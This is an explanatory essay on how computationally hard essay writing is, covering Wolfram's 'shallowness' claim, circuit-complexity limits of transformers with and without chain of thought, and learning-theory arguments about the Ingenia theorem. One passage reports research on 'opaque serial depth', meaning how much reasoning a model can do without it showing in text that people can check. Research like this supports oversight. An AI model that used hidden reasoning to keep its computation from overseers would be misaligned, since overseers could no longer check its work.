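# How computationally hard is writing, and what does the answer imply for AI?

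## What it means to call writing computationally easy

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a task by the resources it requires: the number of elementary operations, how many of them must be done in sequence, the memory and, if a machine has to learn the task, the number of examples it needs. There was little point in applying these measures to essay writing until a machine could write essays, as ChatGPT could when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In February 2023 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, concluded from ChatGPT's success that writing an essay is a "computationally shallower" problem than people had thought. In his view, that success is mostly a discovery about essays and only slightly one about computers, and it gives no reason to expect the same kind of machine to do well at tasks that are computationally hard. Whether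 he is right depends on which measure of difficulty is used and what counts as writing.

### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes learning from examples as compression, in which a system keeps the regularities and drops the rest. If the examples have no regularities, the system can only store them, which can't work once the possible cases far outnumber the examples it can be shown.

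Wolfram holds that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their outcome is to carry out their steps. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 is not irreducible, because multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and dividing by 2 gives the answer without the 999 additions. Wolfram's favourite examples of irreducibility come from cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's colour based only on the cell and its neighbours. Under some of these rules, the pattern is so irregular that nobody knows how to get the thousandth row except by computing the 999 before it.

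The more irreducible computation a system does, the fewer regularities training can exploit, so a system that trains well can't be doing much of it. Wolfram suspects that brains mostly avoid such computation too; hardly anyone can run a program of any length in their head. Since a network that trains well on text can write passable essays, essay writing must have had such regularities all along, and the people who thought it too hard for computers misjudged the task. This doesn't mean that computers have become more powerful in general. Irreducible processes are as hard for them as before, and a chatbot that needs the result of one has to call on an ordinary program. Wolfram repeats in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) that systems that compute more are harder to train.

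Wolfram also tested the trade-off on a small scale in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024). He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide, and then had it continue new runs. It got the simple stretches right but the complicated ones only vaguely right, which is of little use because each error spoils the rows after it. The result fits the argument, but it comes from one small network and one rule. More training improved the predictions, occasionally in sudden jumps, and Wolfram granted that further jumps might have followed.

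In practice, calling a process "irreducible" often means that nobody has found a shortcut for it. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that Wolfram illustrates irreducibility with cellular automata but doesn't formalise it exactly. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) does give a formal definition. Roughly, a function *f* is irreducible if nothing can compute *f*(*n*) without following approximately the same path as computing *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). Showing that a particular process meets such a definition is hard. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* points out that complexity theorists have struggled for decades to prove lower bounds, which are statements that no method can take fewer than a given number of steps. Wolfram's own example in that book was a small machine that no machine with up to four states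 can beat, and he conjectured that larger machines can't substantially beat it either.

This probably matters less to the argument about essays than it seems to. The argument requires only that some processes have no regularities a learner could find in practice, which is hard to doubt, since people design ciphers to be like that. The inference from the network's success to the conclusion that the task is shallow is weaker, and to see why, one has to know what the network does.

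### How a language model produces an essay

A language model is a neural network, in effect one enormous formula, that calculates a probability for every *token* that could come next in a text. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words, such as "ing", and the network behind the first ChatGPT had about 50,000 of them. Given the text "The best thing about AI is its ability to", that network calculates about 50,000 probabilities, one for each token. A program then picks one token, usually with some randomness, because always picking the most likely one makes the text flat and repetitive. The program adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an essay of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs of the network.

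Current models use a design called the *transformer*. It turns each token so far into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list in parallel, mixing in information from earlier tokens. One run through the stack is called a *forward pass*. It contains no loops and yields the probabilities for one next token. How the layers change the lists depends on the network's adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Wolfram counts 175 billion parameters and a longest path of about 400 layers, and each new token requires a calculation with every parameter. This work is usually measured in *FLOPs*, which are arithmetic operations on real numbers. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, a token takes roughly 350 billion FLOPs.

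The parameters are set by *training*. A program gives the network a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. The parameters then stay fixed, and *running* the model takes only forward passes. By Wolfram's rule of thumb, a network that has *n* parameters and needs about *n* words of training text takes about *n* steps per word to run and about *n*² steps to train. Training therefore takes as many steps, to within a small factor, as using the finished model to write a text as long as its training material.

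A single forward pass is shallow in the sense that it performs only about 400 steps in sequence, however many operations run in parallel. Wolfram illustrates this limit with a small transformer he trained on balanced parentheses. After about 10 million examples, it handled short sequences but failed on long ones, being "too computationally shallow" to count reliably. But counting parentheses is not irreducible, since keeping a running total is an obvious shortcut. Wolfram's essay thus uses "shallow" both for doing no irreducible computation and for having too few sequential steps. These are different properties, because a perfectly regular task can still require many sequential steps.

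Writing an essay takes a language model many forward passes. Wolfram himself mentions this "outer loop", in which the network takes in the tokens it has already produced. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest chain could run to 400,000 layer-steps. But each pass adds only a choice among 50,000 tokens, less than 16 bits, to what the next pass could have recomputed from the earlier text. Even so, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports a proof that one released model can simulate any algorithm if its output may grow long enough. The feed-forward limit therefore applies only to each token. It is an empirical question whether a model writing an essay uses the loop for anything deep or just performs a thousand short computations in a row, and the existence of the essay doesn't settle it.

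### The objections

*Is Writing Computationally Easy?* is a short blog post from May 2023. A colleague had asked whether people agreed with Wolfram's statement that essays are easier than we thought, and the blogger disagreed.

The complaint that "computationally easier" has no definition is fair. Wolfram qualified the phrase with "in some sense", and he has since explained it in ways that are not equivalent. In the Reason interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he says language is easier to *predict* than we thought. In an October 2025 livestream, he says language models approximate what people do off the top of their heads. The first claim is about the statistics of text, the second is about human effort, and neither is about depth.

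The blogger cites a Lambda Labs estimate that training GPT-3, the network behind the first ChatGPT, on almost 500 billion words would cost about 4.6 million dollars and take 355 years on a single graphics processor. That doesn't sound easy, but it doesn't contradict Wolfram, who was talking about what the finished network does rather than about training it. His essay also includes the *n*² rule and mentions billion-dollar training efforts.

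The blogger also reads Wolfram as assuming that whatever humans can do must be easy, and objects that learning to write an essay took at least 14 years of varied training, with an English teacher for a mother. This slightly misreads Wolfram, who infers that writing is easy from the network's success, not from people's. But he does list writing essays with recognising a cat among the things people can "readily do", which is odd because essay writing, unlike recognising a cat, is taught at school.

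Finally, the blogger doubts that a language model is writing at all. He or she argues that the model strings together words and phrases that humans have written, whereas a good writer thinks about a topic and then tries to convince someone of something. On this view, readers who take the model's fluency as a sign of thought are making the mistake psychologists call over-attribution. The claim that the model merely repeats human text is too strong. Wolfram calculates that with 40,000 common words, there are more possible 20-word fragments than particles in the universe, so no table of existing text could supply their probabilities. But this doesn't refute the point about communication, which concerns what task the machine has done, a question that measuring computation cannot answer.

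### Five measures of difficulty

At least five different quantities are in play here, and they don't move together.

*Serial depth* is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. *Total computation* is all the computation a trained system uses to produce the text, whether in sequence or in parallel. Writing a thousand unrelated product descriptions takes a thousand times as much computation as writing one, but no more serial depth, because they can all be written in parallel. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* for tasks in which a model types commands into a computer and reads the output. They define "work" as the number of operations a task requires and "depth" as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on the output of the one before. A turn is a much coarser unit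 than a step inside a network. They audited 734 tasks and found that, among the solved tasks that other researchers had generated automatically, 94% needed no more than three sequential turns, however long the tasks looked. Depth also helped predict how hard models found a task, even after accounting for the amount of work.

Depth measures difficulty well enough for school algebra, but it doesn't help with tasks that people do without any steps they could write down. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) nevertheless equates depth with difficulty in general, calling the number of reasoning steps the core definition of cognitive complexity.

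*Predictability* is how little uncertainty remains about the next token, given what came before. It is independent of how much computation is needed to produce the text, though the two are easy to confuse. A run of coin tosses is completely unpredictable but easy to produce. Conversely, Sunehag (2026) stresses in *From Grind to Grasp* that a very short program can completely determine an output, yet producing the output from that program can still take an enormous amount of computation.

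*Learning requirements* are the computation and data needed to acquire the ability. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines a task's difficulty this way, as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. The last measure, *human effort*, is the time and strain of doing the writing plus, if one wants to count them, the years of practice beforehand.

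How hard a task is for people can differ greatly from how much computation it takes. Most adults can multiply two ten-digit numbers by the school method and recognise a familiar face, and these two tasks show the difference. The figure for machine recognition comes from Wolfram and is for a network that identifies handwritten digits, which is surely easier than recognising faces.

| Measure | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | Recognising a familiar face |
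|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Long chain: each column waits for the carry from the last | Short: 11 layers in sequence do it for a digit |
| Running cost | A few hundred operations on single digits | About half a million operations for a digit, more for a face |
| Predictability | The middle digits look random until one has done the sum | Fairly high: a limited set of people, some of whom turn up daily |
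| Cost of learning | The rules fit on a page | Nobody can write down the rules; it takes many examples |
| Human effort | Minutes with paper, misery without | None that anyone notices |

The multiplication takes about a thousandth as much computation as reading one scrawled digit, though people find the multiplication harder. The entry for serial depth describes the method children learn, but computer chips multiply with a far shorter chain of steps by doing more of them in parallel. The depth of a task is the depth of the best method for it, which may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Wolfram's claim about essays is an example: he says there was a shallower method than people had imagined, and that training found it.

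However, training also takes computation. Sunehag uses chess to argue that learning turns deep tasks into shallow ones. A novice has to calculate what an expert sees at a glance, and a transformer trained on the values that a chess engine's search assigned to moves can play strongly without searching. Chess is still as complex as before, but the engine did the searching beforehand, and the transformer's parameters store the useful results. Similarly, if a network writes a decent paragraph with 400 layers per token, the paragraph is shallow *for a system that already has those 175 billion parameters*. We can't infer much from this about how deep the task is for a system that starts from nothing, which is what the blogger's 355 years were about.

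Part of Wolfram's argument still holds. If essay writing had been completely irreducible, no amount of work in advance would have helped, because it would have produced nothing general to reuse. So the success shows that the regularities exist and that a feasible amount of training can find enough of them, which people had doubted. Finding them may still take a great deal of computation. The success also doesn't settle the question for rarer and harder essays, since a learner can do well on typical cases of a deep task and badly on the rest.

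### Three tasks called writing

The measures also give different results depending on what the writer is expected to produce. Wolfram's standard is modest. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023), published a month after his essay on ChatGPT, describes the surprise as an AI that could write "a passable human-like essay". This is the school exercise of writing a few hundred well-ordered words on a set topic, using familiar material. An article in Nautilus concedes that AI does it better than many students, without any genuine thought or understanding, and questions what teachers have been aiming for. Most of the evidence that writing is "shallow" concerns this task.

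Expert prose is a different task. The topic may be just as familiar, but the piece as a whole has to satisfy a demanding reader. Sunehag mentions creative writing in which individual passages are good but the complete story isn't compelling, and says a model giving feedback during training can miss such weaknesses too. If this failure is typical, the difficulty of writing good sentences is a poor guide to the difficulty of writing a good book. A choice on page 3 constrains page 200, and it isn't obvious that a computation that is small and shallow for a paragraph stays so at that length.

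The third task is working out something new to say. The text may be short and plain, and nearly all of the work is in deciding what it should say. *Collections* (2023), a blog essay from the same month as Wolfram's, argues that what ChatGPT does serves little purpose in essay writing. This is reasonable if an essay is meant to make its writer think, though it is a strange claim about the school exercise. The blogger with the 14 years also had this task in mind.

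Sunehag describes a case that shows how large the gap can get. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company said the work took roughly 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, enough for 130 million essays of 1,000 tokens each. Much of that output must have gone into dead ends and duplicated effort, so the total doesn't show the minimum computation the proof requires. The comparison is also uneven because few essays try to solve an open problem in mathematics. But writing up the result took only a tiny part of the computation, and the search took the rest.

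Irreducibility matters here even for very short texts. Any language model can write "The middle cell of the millionth row is black" about a cellular automaton, using one forward pass per token. If Wolfram is right about his cellular automata, doing better than a guess at the cell's color takes a million steps.

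## What complexity theory says about how language models compute

Complexity theorists define "shallow" computation precisely, and over the past few years they have applied the definition to transformers. By that definition, a single forward pass is shallow however large the network is, while a model that writes out its steps and reads them back can reach any depth, given enough tokens. Writing an essay falls somewhere in between, because the model reads back everything it writes, but only some of that text records intermediate steps.

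### Circuits and their depth

Theorists describe a computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates in which signals only move forward. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The *size* of a circuit is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited hardware.

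One circuit handles inputs of one length only. Theorists therefore consider a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. They normally require the size to be *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Without this limit depth would mean very little, since a gigantic lookup table can answer anything in a few layers. Three classes of problems matter here:

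- *TC0* contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. The gates may have any number of inputs, and there is also a majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.
- *NC1* contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the depth.
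- *P* contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step has to wait for the one before.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is also in P. Nobody has proved that the classes differ. In their August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 and P might be the same, though hardly anyone expects it.

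Constant depth is less of a restriction than it sounds. TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. It also includes Wolfram's balanced parentheses, which can be checked without a running count. A string of parentheses is balanced if no stretch from the start has more closing than opening ones, and the whole string doesn't have more opening than closing ones. One majority gate can check each stretch, and another can check the whole string. These gates can all work at once, and a final AND gate combines their results. With some NOT gates added, the circuit is four gates deep whatever the string's length. The task therefore doesn't need more depth for longer sequences, so that isn't why Wolfram's small transformer failed on them.

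What a transformer can compute is sometimes confused with what it learns to compute. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't compute. But addition is easier than multiplication, so it is also in TC0, and the depth bound doesn't rule it out. The experiments cited in the paper show only that trained transformers often haven't learned to extend addition to longer numbers.

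### Why one forward pass stays in TC0

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the proof that it stays in TC0 relies on that. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) describes the idea as replacing each component of the network with a small circuit and wiring the circuits together in the same way as the components. Constant-depth circuits need majority gates to compute *attention*, the part of a layer that mixes in information from earlier tokens, because attention averages over all of those tokens. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper, since the additional tokens are processed in parallel.

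The proof also has to assume a *precision*, the number of bits the network uses for each number. The usual assumption is that precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to record a position in the text and to take an average over all of it. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with a fixed number of bits, the model falls in a smaller class, one without majority gates. A network in that class can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s.

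Unlimited numerical precision could make a transformer far more powerful, but no computer has it. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the TC0 bound holds even at precision well beyond practical levels. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how several groups had tightened the bound earlier, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought still place them inside TC0. Changing the assumptions therefore shifts the bound somewhat, but does not raise it above TC0 for any machine that could be built.

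### Five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on for *n* swaps. The model has to name the final position of every cup. The first three swaps turn ABCDE into CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. A child can follow this, and there are only 120 possible orders, but the task is difficult for a model that has a fixed number of layers and writes nothing down along the way.

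Some tasks of this kind have a shortcut. If someone flips a light switch *n* times, one only needs to know whether *n* is odd. Nobody knows such a shortcut for five cups, because the effect of a swap depends on the swaps before it in a way that no simple tally captures. (With four cups or fewer, constant-depth shortcuts do exist.)

The obvious parallel method combines the swaps in pairs. Some gates merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while others merge swaps 3 and 4, and so on along the list. The next round merges those results in pairs, and the rounds continue until one rearrangement remains. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so the problem is in NC1. But the number of rounds grows with *n*, so a circuit of constant depth has too few layers for this method once the list is long enough.

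This alone doesn't rule out a cleverer method. The reason to doubt that one exists is a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. Following rearrangements of five objects is *NC1-complete*, which means that constant-depth circuits can translate any other problem in NC1 into a cup problem. If TC0 circuits could solve the cups for every *n*, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists conjecture that the classes are different, but nobody has proved it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), which uses nearly the same example with balls, adds that no problem in P is known to be outside TC0. So "a transformer can't track five cups in one pass" is shorthand for "it can't do so for every *n* unless a widely held conjecture is false".

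The cup problem represents many other tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements as its test case because any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into them. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following objects through a video contains the cup problem. Merrill and colleagues prove the same about following a chess game when the moves give only the starting and target squares. They also give an example closer to writing, a story in which five people each hold a coin and keep trading coins.

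In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers didn't learn to combine rearrangements over long sequences. State-space models, which pass a running state from token to token but update it in too simple a way, didn't either. An older kind of recurrent network, which does a full computation on its state at every token, learned to do this with one layer.

Writing the order down after each swap removes the problem. To write CBEDA, a model needs only the previous order, CBADE, and the current swap, so the three-thousandth swap takes no more work than the second. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the transformers mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. When they wrote out the partial results, even those with few layers could do the task.

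Written steps also give a model more information during training, but this can't be the main reason for the difference. Li and colleagues trained further models to predict the same partial results without writing them down and reading them back, and these models did much worse than the ones that wrote.

### How far written steps extend the reach

The general proof by Li and colleagues shows that for any circuit with *T* gates, there is a transformer that simulates it in *T* written steps, one per gate. At each step, the model looks up the next gate's two inputs among the tokens it already has, computes the gate, and writes the result. The new token then enters the network at the first layer like any other input, so its depth is back to 0 no matter how many steps it took to compute.

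This also makes sense of an older experiment. Wei and others found in 2022 that a model told to print a row of dots as long as the steps it replaced did no better than one that answered straight away. The dots gave the model extra passes but carried no results from one pass to the next.

How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for different growth rates, and later proofs have filled in much of the rest. With the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, the picture in 2026 looks roughly like this:

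| Tokens written before the answer, for a question of length *n* | What the model can solve at best |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | The cup problem, and any other task that needs a fixed number of possible states |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can solve |

The second row holds because a chain of log *n* tokens can take only polynomially many forms, so a constant-depth circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a proof that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve strictly more problems.

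The row for P is less practical than it looks, because Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the way the network rescales its numbers. They also acknowledge that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably take too much computation. Every row describes what a transformer can compute with the best possible parameters. Training may not find these parameters, although Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that it does for a one-layer transformer and a version of the cup problem.

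Writing out steps is an inefficient way to add depth. In the construction by Li and colleagues, each token handles one gate, so the number of tokens matches the size of the circuit. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare this with models that feed their internal numbers back into the network without turning them into words. Such a model can handle a whole layer of gates per loop, so the number of loops matches the circuit's depth. For a thousand swaps, this means about ten rounds of merging instead of a thousand written orders. But because a program picks the tokens with some randomness, a model that writes out its steps can solve approximate counting and sampling problems that, under standard conjectures, a loop without randomness can't.

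### The depth of models in use

Growth rates alone aren't enough to work out how deep an actual network is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask how much reasoning a model can do without any of it appearing in its written text, where people could check it. They define *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of computing steps between one readable token and the next, and calculate limits on it for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a reasonably smooth function to one number. Adding up *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

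By this count, producing one token takes at most 4,490 sequential steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with about 1 billion parameters, and at most 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. These numbers are much larger than Wolfram's 400 because each step is much smaller than a layer. For the largest model, the formula is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, and at the maximum length, the text accounts for 340 of the 11,662 steps.

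A model with more parameters isn't necessarily deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also examined a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion were active at a time. Their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The figures are for different text lengths, 512 tokens and the maximum, but length affects depth too little to explain the gap.

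All of these numbers are upper bounds. A much shallower circuit may compute the same thing as the network, and finding the shallowest one is probably intractable. A trained model may also leave most of its available depth unused.

### When writing the steps helps

If limited depth holds models back when they answer immediately, writing out steps should help most on questions that need many steps in a row. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a single-author preprint. Three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 800 questions from each of five standard tests, except the programming test, which has only 164. Each model answered once directly, with a limit of 32 tokens on most tests, and once with up to 2,048 tokens to write out its reasoning.

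| Test | Type of question | Gain from writing steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 54 to 68 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 55 to 68 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 2 to 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 0 to 3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | −29, +9 and +23 |

These differences fit the theory, but the classification behind them is loose. Kurtulush treats the two mathematics tests as "P-complete", meaning as hard as anything in P, and the multiple-choice tests as TC0. Strictly speaking, a fixed list of questions doesn't belong to one class rather than another, and the arithmetic problems need only two to eight steps. Kurtulush also had another language model label the questions by the kind of computation they need, and its labels agreed poorly with the original ones.

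The comparison *within* each test is more convincing. When answering directly, the largest model got 45.5% of the MATH questions with one equation right, but only 15.4% of those with seven or more. When it wrote out its steps, it got between 82% and 89% right, however many equations there were. The number of equations is a rough measure of serial depth, but such a steep fall in direct answering would be hard to explain if the number of steps didn't matter. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain from written steps, since the gain was similar on a version of the arithmetic test with different names and numbers.

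The experiment can't separate the effect of serial depth from that of total computation, because a transformer gets more serial steps only by writing more tokens, and each token adds to both. Kurtulush also predicted that unnecessary steps would lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, but they didn't. The only clear loss was in programming, where the smallest model's score fell 29 points, and Kurtulush has no explanation for it. Direct answers in the programming test could run to 256 tokens, so the models weren't limited to a single step.

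None of the five tests involved writing prose.

### The essay as its own scratch paper

GPT-3 has 96 layers. Wolfram counts 400 because he splits each layer into about four. In writing an essay of 1,300 tokens, or around a thousand words, GPT-3 can therefore run up to about 125,000 layer steps in sequence.

Very little of the computation can use that full depth. Inside the network, information from an earlier token can reach a later token only by moving up the stack of layers. A chain of computation that stays inside the network therefore ends after 96 layers, however long the essay gets. To continue, it has to pass through a written token and start again at the bottom layer, so only computation that goes through the essay's text can use the full depth.

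This arrangement works quite well for an essay that argues in order. If the third paragraph establishes a result, the model can start the fourth from it without deriving it again, just as the model with the cups starts from the last order it wrote. Writers build on earlier paragraphs to help their readers, and doing so also helps a transformer.

It works less well when the text has to depend on something it doesn't state. School essays often give their conclusion in the first paragraph, before any reasoning. This does no harm on a familiar topic, because the model can recall the conclusion without working it out. But if the conclusion depends on a long argument, the model has to produce it under roughly the same conditions as Kurtulush's direct answers. A detective story poses the same difficulty for longer, since each forward pass has to work out who did it from clues written to conceal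 the culprit. Models that write a long chain of thought before the finished text avoid much of this, because they can settle the conclusion or the culprit first. Experiments on a model's internals are needed to determine how much of an unwritten plan it can hold inside the network.

This application calls for caution, because the theorems concern what happens as the input grows without limit, and essays are short. For inputs up to any fixed length, every problem is in TC0, because a big enough lookup table solves it. In the cups example, if a network needed four layers for each round of merging, 96 layers would be enough for 24 rounds, which would cover more than 16 million swaps. The failures in the experiments came at far shorter lengths, and in a deep network they would have more to do with what training finds than with what the layers could do in principle.

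Proofs that don't depend on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 are even further from practice. Kurtulush discusses a 2024 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu, which needs no unproved assumptions, that a transformer of a given size must fail at a certain chain of lookups once the prompt is long enough. For the smallest model in Kurtulush's experiment, the proof applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

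The theorems also concern the worst case. A model that tracks the cups has to get every possible sequence of swaps right, even the hardest. A writer chooses the sequence of events, so a novelist who has lost track of which character holds which coin can have someone count them or never mention them again, and the story may be no worse for it.

The classes also contain problems with one correct answer for each input, whereas an assigned topic has many acceptable essays and no agreed test for telling them from bad ones. Essay writing has no accepted definition as a formal problem, so nobody can say whether it belongs in TC0. Parts of it could be defined, such as checking whether the ending of the coin story agrees with all the trades, which is as deep as the cup problem. Most school essays probably don't involve a problem like that.

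## What learning theory says about learning to write from examples

Even if a network needs little computation to write an essay once it has the right parameters, finding those parameters can take far more. Learning theory studies how many examples and how much time this search requires.

Ciphers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a machine turns every input into a single bit, 0 or 1, using a fast scrambling procedure and a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the output almost instantly. A learner who has seen only inputs and outputs starts with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 150 examples are normally enough to identify the right one. But if the cipher is well designed, nobody knows how to find that key much faster than by trying them all, and until the learner has it, its predictions are no better than coin tosses.

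In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they are based on. Surprisingly many are about learnability. According to these arguments, a computer could write like a person, and a network could hold whatever mechanism this takes, but the network could not learn the mechanism from a feasible amount of data. Most of these arguments are informal, but one group has claimed a proof.

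### The Ingenia theorem

The claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The engineer's problem, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, has these parts:

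- A *situation* is a string of at most *n* bits that encodes everything relevant about the circumstances.
- A *behaviour* is a string of some fixed length. In each situation, people might show some behaviours and not others.
- The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows from a probability distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with a human behaviour.
- The engineer has to find a program of at most *K* bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

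The margin over chance is allowed to shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and 1.1% might be enough. The engineer can even fail on most attempts, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. According to the theorem, no method can meet even these weak requirements in polynomial time.

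The proof uses a puzzle called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The solver is given random examples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1, and is promised that either some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label, or no program of at most *k* bits does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is *NP-hard*, even though the two cases are so far apart. A fast method for it would therefore yield fast methods for a huge class of search problems for which nobody has found one. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved this.

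Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could treat the strings in the puzzle as situations and the labels as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, run the method many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. The method should eventually produce a program that clearly beats a coin toss if a perfect program exists, but it can't if no good program exists. They could therefore solve the puzzle quickly by checking the best program's score. If the puzzle has no fast solution, as supposed, there can't be a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

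Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They say this holds even for language or reasoning alone, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also solve the intractable problem quickly. They call the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have much worse data than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia.

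### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that *D* changes meaning partway through the argument. In the description of the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution comes from the puzzle, provided only that a computer can draw examples from it in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on those other distributions, in which case one couldn't use it to solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction.

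Nothing in the proof depends on people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, though a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to sort pictures by whether they are brighter or darker than medium grey.

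This objection seems decisive. The formal statement of AI-by-Learning requires success given "a way of sampling from a distribution", and Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". That is the general problem of learning from examples, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. Perfect data makes Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder, possibly by much more, so the lower bound fails too.

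Guerzhoy's reply was later published in the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published an answer or a correction, and two of them still treat the theorem as established in later work. Hirahara's result holds, and so does the reduction if it is read as a statement about arbitrary distributions. But the inference from arbitrary distributions to people fails, and the claim that today's systems *must* be decoys depends on it. Careful tests may still show that these systems behave quite unlike people, but that would be an experimental finding. Van Rooij and colleagues are right, as Guerzhoy grants, that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable.

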